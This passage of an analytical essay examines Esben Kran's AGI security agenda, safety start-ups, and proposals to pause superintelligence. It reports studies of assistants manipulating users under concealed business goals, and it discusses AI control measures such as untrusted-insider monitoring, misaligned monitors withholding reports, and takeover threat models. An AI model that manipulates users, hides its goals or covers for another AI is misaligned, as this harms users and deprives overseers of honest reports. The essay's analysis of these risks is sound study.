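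Jiang and colleagues also examined what an outsider could detect without seeing the hidden instruction. Their trained detectors recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose AI judges averaged at most 62%. When the business told the assistant to conceal its goal, the detectors could no longer reliably determine whether the business or the model was responsible. An outside evaluator could therefore warn customers, but would need access to the instructions to assign blame.

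Developers still differ widely on other kinds of manipulation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for things like radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Gaps this large would be surprising if customers or competition were enough to make developers prevent such manipulation.

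### From testing to building

Kran wants outsiders to build defences as well as test models. The cyber-defence group he joined at the 2024 workshop proposed forecasts and AI-written patches, and called the plan "Differential Cyber Defense", meaning defence that helps defenders more than attackers. According to the Foresight Institute summary, the forecasts would give cybersecurity policymakers trustworthy public data, much as the research organisation Epoch AI does for trends in AI. Security experts would fine-tune frontier models to write the patches and would report any flaws responsibly.

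One of the seven members, Keri Warr, was a security engineer at Anthropic, so independence from the labs still allowed for working with them. The plan would have been hard to carry out without access to their models. It also had no obvious paying customer, because everyone benefits from a free patch or a public forecast and each company can wait for another to pay.

Four months later, in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024) discussed work that customers might pay for. Their examples were Lakera, which secures access to language models; Goodfire, which studies the models' inner workings; and more than 20 start-ups that evaluate models. They said these companies varied in how much they helped with containing superintelligence.

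Kran is trying to create more independent organisations through Seldon Lab, which invests in young companies and helps their founders choose problems, find customers and raise money. According to a funding page from Seldon Labs, the first group of companies, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised over $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. Seldon Lab presented a second group of six teams to investors in San Francisco in April 2026. Their projects included autonomous cyber defence for critical infrastructure and new ways to control AI systems.

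Seldon's supporters have much larger expectations. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab*, an advertisement for an online event about the accelerator, opens by claiming, without a calculation, that AGI security "will become the second largest industry in history". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts IT security at about 5–10% of the IT market. If AI security took the same share of the AI market, and the second largest industry needed $3 trillion in yearly revenue, the AI market would have to be worth $30–60 trillion a year, roughly a quarter to a half of today's world economy. For the claim to come true, AI would have to do much of the world's work, or security would have to take a far larger share of spending. Andon Labs, from Seldon's first group, describes the AI safety market as "currently very small", though likely to grow a lot.

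### What difference does Seldon make?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, asked on the funding page about Seldon's "counterfactual impact", meaning what would not have happened without it. Kran credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies. He said it had also made Workshop Labs' funding round succeed, and that the company had independently reported this. He added that Seldon had blocked a "predatory investor" who he estimated might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

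The $565,000 is less than 6% of the $10 million the companies raised, so Kran isn't claiming credit for all of their success. He also admits that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategies, because the founders had strong opinions. But most of his list concerns whether the companies survived and grew. It doesn't show how much safer anyone became, and nobody can check the 40%. His claim that Seldon's impact was "radically higher" than that of an equivalent non-profit accelerator depends on what the companies achieve later.

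A start-up that depends on selling to two or three labs also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere. The danger is greater for companies that judge models than for those that sell locks or patches, since a lab wants locks and patches to work. DarkBench doesn't seem to have this problem, because Claude also did best in the Chinese follow-up.

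Seldon Labs lists drift away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways its programme could fail. It says funders would then still get competent teams building related tools, but with less impact. Kran says Seldon helped companies re-register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That status gives founders legal cover to resist investors. It does less to restrain founders who lose interest in the purpose, because under Delaware law, which many American start-ups choose, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

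Kran also has a financial interest here. Seldon is for-profit, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he also works as a technical partner with Juniper Ventures, an investment firm. If companies come to fear AI attacks and spend heavily on protection, his investments are likely to gain value. This is a reason to be sceptical of his market forecasts, but much less of a reason to doubt evidence that others have collected, such as AISI's cyber tests.

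### The case for safety companies

Hobbhahn makes a more careful case than the one in the advertisement. He thinks safety companies are a good idea only if what customers want is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. If it isn't, the companies do harm by drawing people into less useful work.

Hobbhahn believes some commercial work can also help with AGI safety, for two reasons. Future systems will probably be scaled-up versions of today's, so methods that work now should still be useful later. Some commercial problems also resemble the dangerous ones. A monitor that stops an AI agent from leaking a company's secrets has much in common with one that catches an agent working against its developer. Selling the monitor to thousands of customers would also give its makers far more data than a laboratory could. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the best candidate for this overlap, but says this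 hasn't yet been confirmed in practice. He also has an interest in the argument, since Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation when he wrote it.

Kran also expects that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research, and he thinks investors can supply such sums faster than charities. BlueDot's essay *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026) argues that companies inside the AI supply chain learn which protections are valuable and can deliver them directly to users. It adds that once a protection is on sale, governments can require companies to buy it.

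Critics reply that a good monitor, though meant to make the AI race safer, speeds it up by making AI more reliable and therefore more profitable. A developer of such monitors answered that the effect would be tiny compared with the work of the hundreds of people at the labs who improve models full-time. That is plausible for one start-up, but less so for the second largest industry in history.

Others say that safety companies nearly always abandon their mission. Their usual example is Anthropic, which was founded to work on safety and now builds some of the most powerful models. Defenders respond that one company doesn't establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They also point out that successful start-ups often change direction, and that a company can get rich on an ordinary product first and build the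 safety product later. This only works if the founders still want to and their investors let them.

One critic proposed a useful test, which asks whether the product team at a lab that cares about safety only as far as it makes money could build the same thing. If it could, a separate start-up may add little beyond speed. Cheaper monitoring for business customers could easily fail this test. Honest public comparisons of competing labs and free patches for widely used software would pass, but they are hard to sell. Seldon's own finances reflect this problem, since it has taken $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, alongside private investment.

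## How AGI security relates to alignment and governance

Kran wants more than the monitors and locks that start-ups can sell. He told the Future of Life Institute that he favours a ban, or a very long pause, on general AI systems that are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Tool AI would then be the most capable kind of AI that society deploys. He thinks the default path is a race between the United States and China, and between companies, to release general systems.

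### What superintelligence would be for

Kran argues that most of what people hope to get from superintelligence needs only narrower tools or better distribution of existing solutions. One such tool is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. His example of the distribution problem is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project whose backers said it would help cure diseases. He replies that the same money could go to poor people in Africa or towards ending malaria.

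The World Health Organization estimated that the fight against malaria needed about $8.3 billion in 2023 and received about $4 billion. The gap is less than 1% of Stargate's budget, so Kran is right that many people die for lack of money rather than intelligence. But Stargate's investors expect a return, and cancelling the project wouldn't redirect their money to clinics. Malaria parasites are also becoming resistant to existing drugs, so some of the solutions still have to be invented.

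Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) lend Kran some support in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If trials are the bottleneck, superintelligence may not deliver cures much sooner than a good tool would. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, are more hopeful about general systems, which they expect to help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change.

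Kran concedes that superintelligence might find cures faster. This concession matters more than he suggests, because people die waiting for cures. His case for a pause therefore depends on the danger being large enough to justify the delay.

Docker raised two objections, though he said he was arguing against his own position. One was that complex problems such as climate change or the distribution of resources may need a general agent. Kran asked what obstacle to progress only a superintelligence could remove, and said that questions of politics and generosity come first. That is a good answer about the distribution of resources, where people disagree over who should get what. It is less convincing for scientific problems, because researchers often don't know what is blocking them until they have solved the problem.

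Docker also objected that usefulness pushes AI towards agency, since a system that acts on its own can achieve more than one that waits for instructions. Kran never really answered this, and his own plans illustrate it. He proposes shutting down compromised networks within milliseconds, which would leave no time for a person to approve the decision, and his AI agents would strike back at attackers and sign contracts with each other. Each of these tasks may be bounded enough to count as tool AI, but developers will learn a lot about building more general agents by building these systems.

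### Where the line falls

In August 2025 Kran said the ban on superintelligence would apply to the models "we might have tomorrow", not to those that existed then. The models of December 2026 are far more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, can work for hours without help and break through a hardened company network. It isn't far better than people at nearly everything, so the ban would still allow it. But Kran would limit deployment to tool AI, which excludes Astra because it is too general and autonomous. His position leaves a gap between tool AI and superintelligence, and the frontier models of both 2025 and 2026 fall into it.

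Superintelligence is also hard to recognise in time, because AI doesn't improve evenly. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Yet in a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, company leaders say the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. A regulator who waited for a model to beat people at nearly everything might act only after AI had started building its own successors. Kran similarly fears a surprisingly fast takeoff once AI runs all the code at a lab.

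Other proposals draw a clearer line, and Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human is the closest of them to Kran's view. Aguirre would close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. He would still allow powerful tools, so AlphaFold could be superhuman at its one task. He would enforce the rule with legal limits on computing power and with hardware checks like those he proposed at the 2024 workshop.

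*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also proposes a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People would keep the AI applications they have now. Inspectors can check a limit like this, but it measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually affect much smaller developers.

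### How much alignment can do

The labs' safety plans have more in common with AGI security than Kran's complaints suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train the model to pursue the right goals. One method is to have two copies of a model show a human judge flaws in each other's answers that the judge might otherwise miss. In case the training fails, developers also treat the model as an untrusted insider. They restrict what it can access, record what it does and use a low-compute monitor that passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

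The second line of defence is computer security applied to the AI itself, which is much the same as what Kran wants. Shah and colleagues also mention using AI to strengthen society's defences, such as by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure. This is central to Kran's proposal but only one of many measures in theirs.

The main difference is that Shah and colleagues ask what a developer can do. They leave out "structural risks", which arise from how people, organisations and AI systems interact and which nobody could prevent by fixing a single system. They say these risks often need new norms or institutions. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, and call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical side. They note that if only one developer protects its models, an attacker can switch to a less secure model. Kran would add that the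 attacker's targets therefore need protection too.

Kran complains that the companies hope to align their AI and have it solve everything else. He would have the same staff work on open-source security protocols. Taken literally, this would be a mistake, because many of his defences run on AI and somebody has to make sure those systems are trustworthy. Shah and colleagues warn that misaligned monitors might withhold reports of another AI's bad behaviour. Relying on such monitors could leave a society less safe than knowingly having none.

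His argument is stronger when he asks who will control the AI, since alignment alone doesn't settle that. Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not it goes rogue. Part of this argument also applies to tool AI. A narrow biology model could help someone design a pathogen, so a world that built only tool AI would still need defences.

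The opposite worry is that a misaligned superintelligence would get past any defences. In *The Problem*, first published by MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, with lethal results. If they are right, better email filters and more secure hospitals would make little difference, because a superintelligence could find weaknesses that no defender had thought of.

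Kran seems to accept much of this. He asked why a superintelligence that could take Mercury apart for building material would leave the Earth alone. If nobody builds such a system, his defences only have to stop weaker ones, so the ban is essential to his position. The defences might still expose an early attempt by a less capable AI, which would be valuable. But he gives no reason to think they could contain a superintelligence, and if the ban failed, they would probably fail soon afterwards.

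### Losing power without a catastrophe

Kran also worries that ordinary people could lose out even if the defences work. He draws on essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, among others, about an "intelligence curse". The name refers to the resource curse, in which a government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would need citizens even less.

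Kran uses trade unions to explain the mechanism. Workers won benefits and an end to child labour because they could refuse to work, but a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need them. Docker added that governments could no longer raise much money by taxing wages. Kran therefore doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, will replace wages. He thinks people would receive it only if they still had value to those in power. He doesn't think guns would help either, because governments have fighter jets and autonomous drones.

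This argument may underrate the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete for their support. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. But an election result only takes effect if soldiers, police and officials carry it out, and they are workers too. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers who might refuse an order, while a ruler with enough machines might not need them, which makes Kran's worry more serious than the comparison with oil suggests.

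His remedies are weak by comparison. He says musicians and athletes will keep their value because people care that they are human, and that a very happy monk shows others a state they could reach. Such roles might give people income or meaning, but not much leverage over a government. More usefully, he also proposes protecting citizens through constitutions, laws that AI systems have to follow, and defences that no central power controls. Such defences would also weaken the case for surveillance.

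Limiting development to tool AI wouldn't solve the problem, since narrow tools can replace workers too, and pausing at human level wouldn't solve it either. Plan A, a scenario for slowing AI down that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes such a pause, but in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone lives well on a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, this rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By Kran's argument, someone has to explain why those in power would keep paying it.

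### Alarm, inevitability and the ozone layer

Kran believes technology is now a bigger bottleneck than politics. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so he expects everyone to recognise the danger within a couple of years. Once they do, politicians can put well-prepared proposals into law. But they would still lack the technology, so he wants people to build it now.

Kran criticises those who say a pause or distributed security is impossible, and calls their attitude a "cult of inevitability". He thinks early AI safety researchers made this mistake when they assumed politicians would never understand, and so didn't talk to them. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the industry, whose talk of AGI "adds a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting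 superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Kran takes the prospect of superintelligence more seriously than these critics, but agrees that people have a choice. He goes too far when he calls the belief in inevitability more dangerous than AI risk itself, because the belief does harm mainly by leaving that risk in place.

Kran's favourite example of successful action is the protection of the ozone layer. As he tells it, a scientist found that certain gases were destroying the layer, and the world agreed to stop using them. He says it helped that better and sometimes cheaper alternatives existed.

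The real history took longer and happened in a different order. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but DuPont, the largest producer, opposed wider limits and cut back its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year, DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before the main substitute for refrigerators was on sale. At first they agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs, but they moved to a full phase-out as the alternatives improved.

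So the substitutes mattered, as Kran says, but companies finished them because they expected regulation. This suggests that governments shouldn't wait for AGI security to be ready before they restrict dangerous AI. The comparison is also too optimistic. A new refrigerant does the same job as the old one, while a country that gives up superintelligence may fear losing a decisive advantage to a rival. Cheating is easier to detect with CFCs, too. When factories in eastern China illegally made one of these gases in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in the atmosphere, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

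The alarm Kran predicted arrived in 2026, and *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how it spread that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier.

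Political will is a separate problem, because politicians who know the argument against racing to superintelligence may reject it, or accept it but fear China more. US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which such a race ends in disaster, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But during September's alarm, the Guardian reported that Vance had dismissed AI regulation.

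The statement that Clark reproduces gives another reason for inaction. The company leaders say society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country gains 10 if it and its rival both slow down, loses 20 if it slows down alone, and loses 5 if it races, whatever the rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is better than racing only if *p* is above one half. If the country becomes more alarmed and expects to lose 10 by racing, slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one third.

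Alarm therefore helps, but each side still needs some assurance about the other. Kran's point about technology is a good one here, because better ways to verify an agreement would raise *p*. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Even so, Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Whether a pause fits distributed security

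Kapoor and colleagues would keep Kran's defences but be much more sceptical of his pause. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central, with alignment as only one part of a wider set of defences. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They criticise people who see slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, arguing that these people share the AI companies' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

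Kran combines both views, and the value of his ban depends on which is right about those obstacles. If slow institutions and well-built barriers can hold back even very capable AI, his defences could be enough, and the ban would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. If they can't, the defences would mostly just delay such AI. In the AISI tests, AI got past one serious barrier, a hardened network, but nobody was defending it.

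A pause also needs someone who can stop a company that refuses to comply, which sounds like the central control that Kran wants to avoid. He can reconcile the two as long as training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, because inspectors then only have to watch a few companies. He already accepts central control of the chip supply chain for this reason.

Plan A in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, describes how this might work. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator. This is somewhat closer to distributed security than a secret government project would be, because two rivals check each other,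 but it still gives governments a great deal of control over large-scale computing.

The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips. A training run that takes one month on a country's declared chips would take about five and a half years on the hidden 1.5%. If algorithms became eight times as efficient, it would take about eight months. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors estimate a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

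Better chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a computer the size a university might own, and a deal based on inspecting large data centres would no longer work. Astral Codex Ten says that halting this progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Inspectors would have to look into ordinary laboratories and perhaps homes, which is the surveillance state Kran set out to prevent. His pause is therefore compatible with his distributed security for perhaps a decade or two, but a permanent ban would conflict with distributed security.

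Plan A aims to finish before that happens. In its scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and the AI is kept in guarded data centres and used to work on alignment. These controls aren't expected to hold a true superintelligence, so Plan A would allow one to be built only after alignment is solved. Kran would use the pause to work on defences and tool AI, but he hasn't said what conditions would allow it to end.
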